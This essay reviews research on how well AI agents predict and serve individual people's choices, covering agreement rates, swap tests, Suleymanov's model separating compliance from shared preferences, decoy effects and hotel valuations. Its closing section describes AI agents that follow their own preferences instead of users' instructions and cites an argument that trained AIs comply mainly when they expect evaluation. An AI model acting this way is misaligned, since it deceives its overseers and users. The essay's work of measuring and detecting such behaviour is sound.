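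The published figures for the prisoner's dilemma are enough to estimate a swap gap. The interview version predicted that 75% of people would cooperate, and 64% did, so randomly matched pairs would agree about 57% of the time. The real pairs agreed 60% of the time, which gives a gap of 3 points. For the demographic version, both agreement rates are about 63%, so the gap is zero. The interview version's predictions therefore reflected slightly more information about the individuals, even though its agreement rate was lower.

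The same test works for closeness. In the example about lack of control, each full twin is one point away from its own person, but after a swap the full twins are two points away on average. The demographic twins are one point away before and after the swap.

Swapping one person for another is an easier test to pass when the two differ demographically. If Ana is a young liberal and Ben is an elderly conservative, an AI that knows only Ana's age and politics may pass. Swapping Ana with someone who has the same demographic profile is a stricter test, because any remaining gap in agreement has to come from something other than that profile.

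*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) uses a related test on AIs that simulate users. A judge model tries to identify which persona produced a set of answers, and the researchers compare its success with the results of 10,000 random shuffles of the persona labels. In tests with 75 personas, the judge's top choice was correct 9% of the time on average for one type of answer, compared with 1.3% for guessing if it was choosing among all 75. But this only tests whether the personas can be told apart, and an AI could play 75 distinct characters without resembling any real person.

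The swap gap can be near zero even if the AI knows Ana perfectly, because when nearly everyone picks the same option, the AI's choices will match Ben's almost as often as hers. The menus must be ones on which people choose differently, and they should not repeat questions that Ana has already answered for the AI.

People's own choices can show how large a gap to expect. In the life-stories study, people agreed with their own later choices 13 points more often than with another person's. The expected swap gap for GPT-5.4 was zero when it was told nothing about the participants.

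## How well do AI agents match the people they choose for?

In their lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang compared an agent given a participant's 13 earlier choices with one given only the participant's written instruction. They also tested agents with less information and a standard economic model without AI. The table shows how often each matched people's own choices from the 13 new pairs, averaged over 267 participants.

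| What the prediction used | Agreement |
|---|---|
| AI with nothing about the person | 65% |
| AI with the person's choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| AI with the person's written instruction | 71% |
| AI with an instruction that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| AI with all 13 choices | 74% |
| Economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The AI matched about one more choice out of 13 when it had personal information. It matched roughly 8.5 without that information, 9.2 with the instruction, and 9.6 with the choices.

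Some of that gain may not come from learning about the individual. Two easy choices raised the rate by 3 points, though they can't reveal much about one person because nearly everyone answers the easy pairs the same way. They may have corrected the AI's assumptions about how people in general choose. Giving the AI a stranger's 13 choices, as in the swap test, would show how much of the remaining gain depends on using the person's own choices.

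The economic model estimates how strongly someone dislikes risk and allows for random errors. Its 75% agreement rate is not statistically distinguishable from the 74% of the agent that was shown the person's choices, and the two picked the same lottery 80% of the time. So Claude Opus 4.5 learned about as much from those choices as a simple formula did.

### Easy, behavioural and hard pairs

Ellis and Huang sorted the pairs into three types. On the two easy pairs, the agent with the choices matched people 99% of the time and the agent with the instruction 95%. On the other 11 pairs, the rates were about 70% and 66%, so the easy pairs raise both agents' overall rates.

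Six of those 11 were "behavioural" pairs, which test for a well-known inconsistency in people's choices. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. When both chances are cut to a quarter, the same person may prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this switch, but people often make it. On these pairs, the agent with the choices matched 70% of people's picks and the agent with the instruction matched 66%.

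The five hard pairs had similar average payments and no obvious shortcut for choosing between them. The agreement rates on these pairs were 69% and 66%, and people might not match their own choices much more often. Four of the five hard pairs in the first round came from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, and the new ones were close variants. Students in that experiment made the same choice about 70% of the time when they faced a hard pair again. If Ellis and Huang's participants were equally inconsistent, the highest agreement rate an AI could achieve would be between 70% and 82%.

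### Why did instructions do worse?

Ellis and Huang think people struggle to put their preferences into words. To test this, they showed Claude each participant's 13 choices and had it write an instruction, following the same directions the participants had received. A new agent that saw only this instruction reached 73% agreement, significantly better than with people's own instructions and about as good as with the choices themselves. A written instruction can therefore convey nearly everything useful in the 13 choices.

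It's less clear that people were unable to write such instructions. Theirs averaged only 239 characters, or a few sentences, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, so some participants may just not have wanted to write more. The content also differed. People used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, and Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did.

Not every AI writes better instructions than people do. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it reached 71% agreement using instructions it wrote itself, no better than with people's own instructions, and 74% using Claude's.

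A few choices worked as well as the written instruction. On average, two were enough if they were hard or behavioural, but no two easy choices were enough. Further choices added less and less. The test favoured choices in one respect, because most of the new easy and hard pairs were slight variations on pairs the person had already answered.

The agent given the person's choices and the agent given their instruction picked different lotteries in 25% of cases. Each pair had only two lotteries, so exactly one agent matched the person each time. The agent with the choices had an overall agreement rate 3.4 points higher before rounding, so it must have matched the person in about 57% of these cases. When Claude had both kinds of information, it followed the instruction in 67% of these cases, although the instruction predicted the person's choice less reliably. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction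 in 49% of the cases where its own two agents disagreed.

### Do some people do better with instructions?

The agent given a participant's choices scored higher for 46% of participants, the agent given an instruction did so for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Ellis and Huang describe this as substantial variation between people. It seems to suggest that about one person in four would do better writing instructions than handing over their choices.

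Thirteen choices per person can't support that conclusion. The agents differed on only about three pairs per person, so a single match could decide which came out ahead. Suppose everyone were alike, with a 25% chance that the agents disagree on each pair and a 57% chance that, when they do, the agent with the choices is the one that matches the person. Luck alone would put that agent ahead for about 49% of people and behind for 30%, with 22% tied. The real results vary no more than this.

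Comparing groups of people gives better evidence. Ellis and Huang counted how many of four possible inconsistencies each person showed on the behavioural pairs in the first round. The two agents did about equally well for people with none. Each additional inconsistency lowered the agreement rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the instruction and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices, so the gap between them widened. Careless answers should instead have lowered both rates and brought them closer together. Preferences that break the textbook rules may therefore be easier to show an agent through choices than to describe in an instruction.

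Participants also decided which of the two agents would choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that went on to score higher, which is not significantly better than chance. But these scores are so noisy that people with good judgment would not have done much better. If everyone had picked the agent with the choices, 62% would have been right.

Their beliefs are more informative, because averages over many people vary less. People who picked the agent given the instruction expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent given the choices correctly expected it to do better, but greatly overestimated by how much.

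### When past choices don't help

Language models don't always learn from a person's choices as well as Claude did here. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney. The models' predictions of that person's other decisions showed little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples correctly predicted 82% of those other decisions, so the examples contained useful information that the language models didn't use.

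In *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of people's choices in story games, GPT-5 used players' histories to predict 8,293 choices and got 34.2% right. Always picking the most popular option would have got 36.4% right. An older recommendation method, which looks for patterns shared across players, got 37.7% right. Its accuracy was 38.9% when the history came from the same game and 29.1% when it came from other games.

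### Shopping

A real shop can offer an almost unlimited number of options. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people use Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to look for products such as an office chair or a hiking jacket. They then gave the same tasks to a digital twin of each person, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was given the person's demographics, personality and shopping habits.

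The person and the twin chose the same product only about 2% of the time. With two tasks each, that is one or two matches in the whole study. But 2% is probably well above chance in a shop as large as Amazon, and in many of the mismatches the person may have liked the twin's jacket just as much as their own choice.

The twins seemed much better at predicting whether someone would buy anything. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed purchases and false predictions of a purchase, was 0.9 out of 1. But the tasks encouraged people to put something in the cart. If 82% of them did, a twin that always bought something would also score 0.9.

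In *APeB*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a more manageable menu. They collected 5,648 real purchases from a video platform with a built-in shop and had language models pick the product each person bought from those the person had looked at. Each menu included at least nine other products from the same category. The models could also see up to 60 days of the person's activity, including products and videos the person had viewed.

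The models did well when they saw the person's last, most specific search, such as "oversized long-sleeve", or when the researchers replaced the other products with random ones. When they saw a vague early search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and had to choose among products the person had really considered, they did no better than an existing search system trained for the task. The researchers attribute this weakness, which random products would have hidden, mainly to poor use of the person's history.

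### Ranking every option

An agent that chooses from changing sets of options needs to know more than a person's favourite. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, tested whether language models could rank 40 objects, such as an umbrella and a laptop, by how useful they would be on a car journey. The 23 situations varied in details such as destination and weather. The researchers compared the models' rankings with the preferences of one made-up user.

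Their best method asked GPT-4 about every pair of objects in both orders, then gave each object a point for a win and half a point for a tie. The resulting ranking agreed with the user on 85% of the pairs in which the user preferred one object. Asking for the whole ranking at once gave 94% agreement, but GPT-4 produced a usable ranking in only 7 of the 23 situations.

The 85% figure leaves out pairs that the user liked equally, such as an umbrella and a raincoat. On average, the user sorted the 40 objects into fewer than four groups of equally liked objects, while GPT-4's ranking had more than 24 groups. An agent using GPT-4's ranking might remind someone to take an umbrella when they already had a raincoat.

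The researchers also used a measure that penalises mistakes about ties, but it has the opposite flaw. Llama 2 came close to the best score (a penalty of 177, compared with 167 for the best) by treating nearly all 40 objects as equally good, even though an agent that did this would be no help in choosing between them.

These models date from 2023. The study also tests common sense more than knowledge of an individual, since most people would presumably agree that an umbrella is more useful than a laptop in the rain.

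### A pull towards popular options

*The Basic B*** Effect*, by Matz and colleagues at Columbia Business School and the University of Antwerp, examined whether agents' choices are more popular or less varied than people's own.

In the first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 users. Each user already followed both pages in each pair, so the study can show which of a person's interests an agent favours, but not how often the AI agreed with the person. The AI chose popular pages more often than random picks from the same pairs would have. Telling it about the user reduced this effect by more than half, but also concentrated its choices on fewer topics.

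In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. An agent running on GPT-5-mini, with no information about the person, chose items that were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than people's own choices. But an agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose items that were 0.74 standard deviations less popular than the person's own choices. Columbia Business School's summary, which covers only the Facebook study, reports that both kinds of agent push people towards the mainstream. The newer results contradict this for personalised agents.

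People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks from their personalised agents. The main exception was agents that had seen the person's other choices of the same kind, such as their film choices when picking films. So personalised agents can make a group's choices look suitably diverse while picking obscure films for the wrong people.

### How well do relatives do?

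Perhaps 70% agreement is the most anyone could expect, even from someone who knows the person well. For comparison, when a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, doctors often ask a relative to decide as the patient would have.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies of how well representatives predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their relatives or other chosen representatives independently predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-representative pairs and 19,526 predictions, the representatives were right about 68% of the time.

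Representatives whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' wishes no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Discussing those wishes beforehand didn't help either, although some studies found otherwise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which the median agreement rate was 71%, includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussions to better predictions and a 1997 study in which representatives did better after listening to the patient talk about their values.

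Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for representatives in the same situations. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these situations were easier to judge.

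Relatives can do worse than simply guessing the most common answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of people considered treatments for a stroke. The representatives' average agreement rate was 76.5%, but their kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. For three of the four decisions, the table compares their predictions with guessing the most common answer for everyone.

| Decision | Representative's prediction | Most common answer |
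|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

People who have known a patient for years evidently can't always predict which treatment the patient would choose. Their familiarity may also lead them to predict an unusual choice when the patient would have made the common one. Outperforming relatives is therefore a weak test of an AI on this task, and an AI might do it without any information about the patient as an individual.

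### AI predictions of patients' choices

In Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between cancer treatments that differed in cost, expected survival and effects on health. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it correctly predicted 70.5% of the other 20. Its accuracy was 53% with five examples and 64% with ten, and adding more examples beyond ten made little difference.

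The researchers describe this accuracy as comparable to that of human representatives. But the 50 patients were synthetic, with choices the researchers had generated from real patients' responses. Those choices also differed from the ones relatives face, so similar percentages don't show that the AI is as skilled as relatives are.

The same team found high agreement much sooner in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, where 605 synthetic patients chose between donor kidneys. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% of choices after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. One choice reveals little about a patient's priorities, so most of the 75.5% probably came from what GPT-4 had already learned about which kidneys people would prefer.

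A team at the National University of Singapore is developing an AI that learns a patient's values and suggests treatments to match. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. The strength of this result depends on the number of choices compared. Thirteen matches out of 15, for example, would give this rate with a 95% interval from 62% to 96%.

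The fairest way to compare programs with relatives is to have both predict the same people's answers to the same question. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) did this with data from 1,811 Swiss adults who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained three prediction programs, one on demographics, one on information likely to be in medical records, and one on more detailed personal information. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. Since even the program trained on demographics did better, a program can outperform a partner without knowing the individual, as with the stroke decisions.

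## Does agreement show that the AI shares the person's preferences?

If an agent chooses exactly as a person would, it may share the person's preferences or it may only be complying with them. Nobody could tell which from its choices until it stopped complying.

Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model turns this distinction into a formula. Each time the AI chooses, it follows the person's utility with probability α (alpha) and its own utility otherwise. Compliance is α, and alignment is how similar the two utilities are. The AI's own utility only describes how it chooses when it isn't following the person, so the model doesn't assume that the AI has feelings about the options.

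The model applies the Luce rule to both utilities, turning each option's share of the total into a probability. The chance that the AI picks option x is

P(x) = α × u(x) / U + (1 − α) × v(x) / V

Here u is the person's utility, v is the AI's own, and U and V are their totals over the whole menu.

If v is proportional to u, the AI chooses the same way whichever utility it follows. If α is 1, the AI never uses v. In both cases, its choice probabilities equal the person's on every possible menu. Suleymanov proves that no amount of choice data can then distinguish an AI that shares the person's preferences from one that only complies with them.

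### Three restaurants

A tester can learn more when the AI's probabilities differ from the person's. Suleymanov's first example has three options, which could be a Thai, an Italian and a Mexican restaurant. The table shows how often the person and the AI pick each one.

| Menu | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Thai 1/2, Italian 1/3, Mexican 1/6 | 1/3 each |
| Thai or Italian | Thai 3/5, Italian 2/5 | Thai 7/15, Italian 8/15 |
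| Thai or Mexican | Thai 3/4, Mexican 1/4 | 1/2 each |
| Italian or Mexican | Italian 2/3, Mexican 1/3 | Italian 8/15, Mexican 7/15 |

The person's choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For example, the odds that they choose Thai over Italian are 3 to 2 whether or not the Mexican restaurant is an option. Utilities of 3 for Thai, 2 for Italian and 1 for Mexican explain all the person's choices.

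The AI's choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because its odds of choosing Thai over Italian are even on the full menu but 7 to 8 without the Mexican restaurant. This happens when the AI sometimes follows its own utility and sometimes the person's. If its own utility favours Mexican food, many of the picks it makes by that utility from the full menu go to the Mexican restaurant, and most of its Thai and Italian picks come from following the person. Without the Mexican restaurant, the picks it makes by its own utility must go to Thai or Italian, and they shift the odds towards Italian.

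The size of this shift reveals α. The first step is to measure how much the AI's odds change between the full menu and the pair:

P(Thai, full) × P(Italian, pair) − P(Italian, full) × P(Thai, pair)

For the AI, this is 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15, or 1/45. It would be zero if the odds were the same on both menus.

The second step makes the same comparison but combines one chooser's probabilities with the other's. With the AI's probabilities for the full menu and the person's for the pair, the result is 1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5, or −3/45. With the person's probabilities for the full menu and the AI's for the pair, it is 1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15, or 5/45. The two results add up to 2/45.

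Suleymanov proves that α is the first result divided by this total. Here α is (1/45) / (2/45), or 1/2, which means the AI follows the person half the time.

The last step is to remove the person's influence from the AI's choices:

AI's own probability = (AI's probability − α × person's probability) / (1 − α)

On the full menu, this gives 1/6 for Thai, 1/3 for Italian and 1/2 for Mexican. The AI's own utilities are therefore 1, 2 and 3, the reverse of the person's ranking.

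### What the agreement rate would have shown

Now suppose a tester measures only the agreement rate. The person and the AI each choose from the full menu without seeing the other's pick. A perfect copy of the person would agree with them 39% of the time:

(1/2)² + (1/3)² + (1/6)² = 14/36

The half-compliant AI would agree with the person 33% of the time, compared with 28% for an AI with the same opposed utilities and no compliance.

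| AI | All three | Thai or Italian | Thai or Mexican | Italian or Mexican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 39% | 52% | 63% | 56% |
| Follows the person half the time | 33% | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| Never follows the person | 28% | 47% | 38% | 47% |

On the full menu, an AI with the person's exact preferences would agree with the person only 11 percentage points more often than one that ranks everything in reverse. A 95% interval around 39% would exclude 33% only after about 300 choices from that menu. None of these AIs would match the person as often as one that always booked the Thai restaurant, which would match half the time.

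The agreement rate also can't show why the half-compliant AI scores 33%. An AI that ignored the person and was indifferent between the restaurants would also pick each a third of the time. With suitable utilities, an AI with any compliance from zero to just under two thirds could do the same. For example, the AI could follow the person 60% of the time and have utilities of 1, 4 and 7.

A tester can separate these explanations by changing the menu. If only Thai and Italian are available, the indifferent AI would choose Thai half the time, while the AI in the example chooses it only 47% of the time. But a tester who removed only the Italian restaurant would find no violation of IIA, because the AI's odds of Thai over Mexican are even whether or not the Italian restaurant is available.

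A gap between 50% and 47% is also hard to detect. The tester would need roughly 1,700 of the AI's choices from the pair and 2,600 from the full menu for the difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Collecting that many choices from an AI is feasible, but models whose internal workings are public can be tested without repeating the question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked such models to answer with a single letter, then read the probability of each letter directly.

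The formula also uses the person's probabilities, for which there is no such shortcut. Suleymanov suggests that researchers could instead generate the choices of an imaginary person. This would show how well an AI follows preferences that researchers have given it, but not how closely its own preferences resemble a real customer's.

### When only the AI's choices are visible

A company that runs shopping agents may have millions of records of what the agents bought and none of what the customers would have bought themselves. Suleymanov shows that if there are at least four options and the AI's choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the agents' records are enough to recover both utilities and how often each one determines the choice, except in rare coincidences. The records aren't enough to tell which utility is the person's.

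In Suleymanov's second example, one utility gives four options the values 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the other gives them 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first utility determines 75% of the choices. An analyst who knows only the choices starts by solving an equation for each option's possible values. For the second option, the solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Only two of these can be right.

Each pair of solutions implies a different split between the utilities. If the second option's values are 2 and 0.8, the split is 75–25. If they are 2 and 1.34, it is 59–41. The remaining pair would require one utility to determine more than 100% of the choices, which is impossible. The third option allows 75–25 or 94–6, and the fourth allows only 75–25. The split has to be the same for every option, so it must be 75–25.

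The analyst knows that the data reflect two opposite rankings, but the data would look the same whether the AI followed the person 75% or 25% of the time. Asking the person to choose between the first and fourth options would probably show which rate is correct, because the two rankings put those options in opposite orders.

If the AI's choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the analyst learns much less than if they violate it. The AI may share the person's preferences, comply perfectly, or ignore the person completely and follow its own preferences. So very consistent choices are not evidence that an agent is serving its user.

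### Other reasons for breaking IIA

In the model, a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a sign that two utilities conflict. But AIs also violate IIA when there is nobody to comply with.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models on choices between investments, without telling them whose money it was or how much risk to take. The models nearly always ranked the investments consistently, and they preferred higher returns and lower risk. But adding a third investment that was worse than both others could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. The change rarely reversed the ranking, so it would affect a model's choice mainly when the model was close to indifferent.

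Results from Rajput and colleagues suggest that a model's choices also depend on how it reads the list of options. The task was to sort texts by topic, which doesn't involve anyone's preferences. When they added a third option to a pair, the odds Jev gave between the original two typically shifted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, depending on which option was added. The odds hardly moved in Kev-4B, which scores each option separately. In a small Qwen model that read all the options together, they typically shifted by a factor of two to three.

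A decoy effect could therefore make an AI seem to have a hidden conflicting preference. Suppose an AI ranks the three restaurants as the person does, but more decisively. When offered only Thai and Italian, it picks Thai 70% of the time. The Mexican restaurant acts as a decoy that makes Thai look better, so on the full menu the AI picks Thai 70% of the time, Italian 20% and Mexican 10%. Suleymanov's formula gives a compliance of 91%. A tester who relied on that figure alone would conclude that the AI goes against the person's ranking on the other 9% of choices, although it has the same ranking.

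Checking the model's other conditions can reveal this mistake. Every violation of IIA has to give the same α, α has to lie between 0 and 1, and the AI has to pick each option more often than α times the person's own rate. The person picks the Mexican restaurant 1/6 of the time, so an AI that followed them 91% of the time would pick it more than 15% of the time. This AI picks it only 10% of the time, so the model doesn't fit, and the 91% can't be read as how often the AI follows the person.

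Even a good fit wouldn't prove that the AI has one fixed set of preferences. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined how much money language models would accept on a user's behalf for putting up with an inconvenience. It found that switching the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, in some cases about a hundredfold. A model's preferences can also change with the persona it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of preferences in the internal activity of two models as they chose between tasks. When the researchers strengthened the pattern associated with the default assistant's preferences, every persona's choices shifted. Different personas may therefore share some internal mechanisms even when their preferences differ.

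### An AI that misreads the menu

Suleymanov assumes that the AI identifies the options correctly. Kops and Tsakas (2026) drop this assumption in *Choice via AI*. In their model, the AI has a strict ranking and always picks the highest-ranked option from what it takes to be the menu, but it may overlook options or include ones that aren't on the actual menu. For example, if someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, the AI may recommend one from a political science journal because it has a broader definition of economics than the person does.

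The only limit on these mistakes is that adding options to a menu can't make the AI stop considering an option it considered before. Kops and Tsakas prove that, under this limit, all the AI's recommendations may fit the person's preferences even though its own ranking differs from the person's.

Suppose the person ranks the restaurants Thai, Italian, Mexican, and this time always picks their favourite. The AI ranks them Mexican, Thai, Italian, but it mistakes the Mexican restaurant for the Italian one. On the full menu, it thinks the choice is between Thai and Italian, so it recommends Thai. It also recommends Thai on the other two menus that include it, and Italian when the choice is Italian or Mexican. All four recommendations match what the person would have chosen.

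If the developer fixes the mistake, the AI will recommend the Mexican restaurant whenever it is available, and agreement will fall from four out of four menus to one. Kops and Tsakas suggest that more training could correct an AI's misreadings. In a case like this, the correction would make the recommendations worse, because the misreading had been hiding the difference in preferences.

A stricter condition, called double monotonicity, makes the AI's ranking fully recoverable. It requires that whenever the AI understands one menu as containing another, the first menu really does contain the second. The AI in the example fails because it reads "Italian only" and "Mexican only" as the same menu, though neither contains the other. A tester can check for this by offering each restaurant alone. If the AI returns the Italian restaurant both times, its recommendations on longer menus don't reliably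 reveal its ranking.

An AI can pass this check and still misread the menu. If it swapped all the names around consistently, an analyst could recover its ranking and find out whether that ranking matched the person's, even while the AI kept recommending places that weren't on the menu.

### Comparing trade-offs

Another approach is to estimate how much weight the person and the AI give to each feature of the options.

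Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated what language models would pay for features of a hotel room. Acting as a user's assistant, each model made 240 choices, each between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, access to a club lounge and other extras. The researchers fitted a standard choice model to the choices to calculate willingness to pay, the price increase that would exactly cancel out a feature's appeal. They compared the results with estimates for people from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues.

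The table shows willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars when the models knew nothing about the user. HK$100 is about US$13.

| Feature | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Club lounge | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Alcohol in the free minibar | 226 | 165 | 304 | 325 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 128 | 377 | 1,287 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

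The models valued the view less than the average person did, and the lounge and free cancellation more. An agreement rate could easily fail to show this. Suppose a guest with the average values in the table and GPT-4o each choose between two rooms that differ only in price and lounge access. Both take the lounge if it adds HK$400, and neither does if it adds HK$1,600. They disagree if it adds HK$800 or HK$1,200. A test that used only the smallest and largest price differences would show perfect agreement, even though GPT-4o would pay three times as much for the lounge as the guest would.

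Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference point rather than the right answer, because the figures are averages and a particular guest might value the lounge as much as GPT-4o does. Some of the models' figures were also unstable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms, GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193.

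The prompt's wording also mattered. Removing the mention of the lounge's breakfast and evening cocktails cut the models' average value for the lounge by about half. A longer description of the view, with sunsets and famous people's boats, nearly doubled Gemini's value for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. If a hotel can change what an agent will pay by adding a sentence, it is hard to say what the agent's own preferences are.

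Information about the user had even larger effects. After seeing three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room, Gemini valued the lounge about ten times as highly as before. When the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. For a business traveller who wanted a comfortable stay and whose company was paying for everything, it valued the lounge at HK$92,562 (about US$12,000). The high figure makes some sense because the traveller wasn't paying, but Gemini seems to have treated a general description of the user as a nearly absolute rule. A real student might pay a little more for a room they could cancel.

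Qi and colleagues propose XChoice, a method that makes a similar comparison for decisions about how to divide a fixed total. They used diaries from 4,307 Americans who had recorded how they spent a day. They gave five language models each person's age, sex, race, education and weekly income, and each model divided the day's 1,440 minutes among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. The researchers then estimated how each characteristic affected the value of each activity, once from the diaries and once from each model's answers.

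Cosine similarity measures how closely the two sets of weights match, from 1 for the same pattern to −1 for a reversed one. Claude 3.7 did best, scoring 0.78 for work. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 for leisure but below zero for the other two activities, and Qwen 2.5 scored below zero for all three. In the diaries, people living with a spouse put less weight on work (−0.24). The effect was about half as large in Claude 3.7's answers (−0.12) and slightly positive in GPT-4o's (+0.05). But the prompt didn't mention marital status, so these gaps may only reflect missing information. Black respondents put more weight on leisure than white respondents, while all five models predicted the opposite.

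These weights are weaker evidence about preferences than they may seem. People's working hours depend on their employers and children as well as on what they enjoy, so a model might get the weights wrong because it misjudges people's circumstances. The researchers gave two models extracts from academic papers about time use. For the effect of living with a spouse, this raised GPT-4o's similarity to people from 0.28 to 0.74 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.70 to about zero. If a few extracts can change the weights that much, the weights probably reflect what the model believes about people's lives more than what it prefers. The method also compares groups, so it can't show whether a model makes the same trade-offs as a particular person.

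Even perfectly matching trade-offs wouldn't show that an AI shares a person's preferences, because an AI that complied perfectly would make the same trade-offs as the person on every menu, whatever its own preferences were. Comparing trade-offs can reveal differences that don't show up in an agreement rate, but Suleymanov's result still applies.

### The right decision for the wrong reasons

An AI adviser's explanations may not show that it shares a person's values, even if it recommends what the person would have chosen and gives the person's own reasons.

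Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people care about an adviser's reasons as well as its decisions. They had 121 people in the US and the UK fill in a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who values kindness above achievement, the three AI advisers replied as follows:

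- The first matched both the decision and the reasons. It recommended going to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- The second matched only the decision. It recommended going, because turning up shows competence and strengthens your reputation.
- The third matched only the reasons. It recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

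When asked which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, participants chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may like to hear an alternative based on values they hold.

This preference disappeared when participants considered the advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, and no other adviser became a clear favourite. Participants could also refuse all the advisers. They did so 12% of the time when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them.

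The study measures which advisers people want, not whether an adviser that matches someone's decisions or reasons will go on to choose well for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new ones. The researchers also never asked participants what they would decide in each dilemma, but assumed they would favour the option that went with their higher-scoring value. Someone who values kindness might still have decided to stay at home to prepare, in which case the adviser meant to match only their reasons would have matched their decision too.

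The way the researchers made the replies also shows why an AI's stated reasons are poor evidence of its preferences. They had GPT-5.5 argue for both decisions in every dilemma, using each of the two values. A model that can justify either decision from either value can also give users whatever reasons they would like to hear.

### Does it matter, if the AI complies?

One could reply that an agent's own preferences hardly matter if it reliably follows the person's. An accountant who would never buy bonds for themselves can still buy them for a client who wants them, and the client loses nothing. An agent can also choose badly without conflicting preferences, as the agent in Ellis and Huang's example did when it followed instructions and booked the cheapest flight.

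This reply works if lapses in compliance are rare enough given the stakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases for someone and follows its own preferences on 1% of them. If its preferences are close to the person's, those ten purchases might waste a few cents each. If it prefers nonrefundable tickets and each one wastes $500, the total loss is $5,000. A tester who knows less about the agent's own preferences therefore needs its compliance to be more reliable.

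Testing for very high compliance takes a lot of data. An agent that lapses on 1% of choices has about a 5% chance of making 300 choices without a lapse. To rule out a lapse rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3,000 choices. Even then, the test would detect a lapse only when the AI's own preferences led it to choose differently from the person.

The agent also needs instructions that cover the choice, because without them it will probably use its own preferences. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested avoided risk when nobody had told them how much to take, but some avoided it more than others, so the same vague request would lead to different investments depending on the model. The researchers also trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. If developers could do this for individual customers,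 an agent would depend less on complete instructions.

Instructions don't always override a model's own preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that language models favour some information sources over others, sometimes regardless of content, and that simple instructions often don't prevent this. A user who asked such an agent to judge news stories only on their content might still get stories from the outlets the model favours.

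Finally, compliance has to continue when nobody is checking. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training an AI by scoring its behaviour tends to produce one that complies when it expects to be evaluated. Suleymanov proposes estimating α separately from laboratory tests and from real use, and treating a lower value in real use as a sign of deception. The comparison would be difficult, because α and 1 − α fit data from real use equally well.

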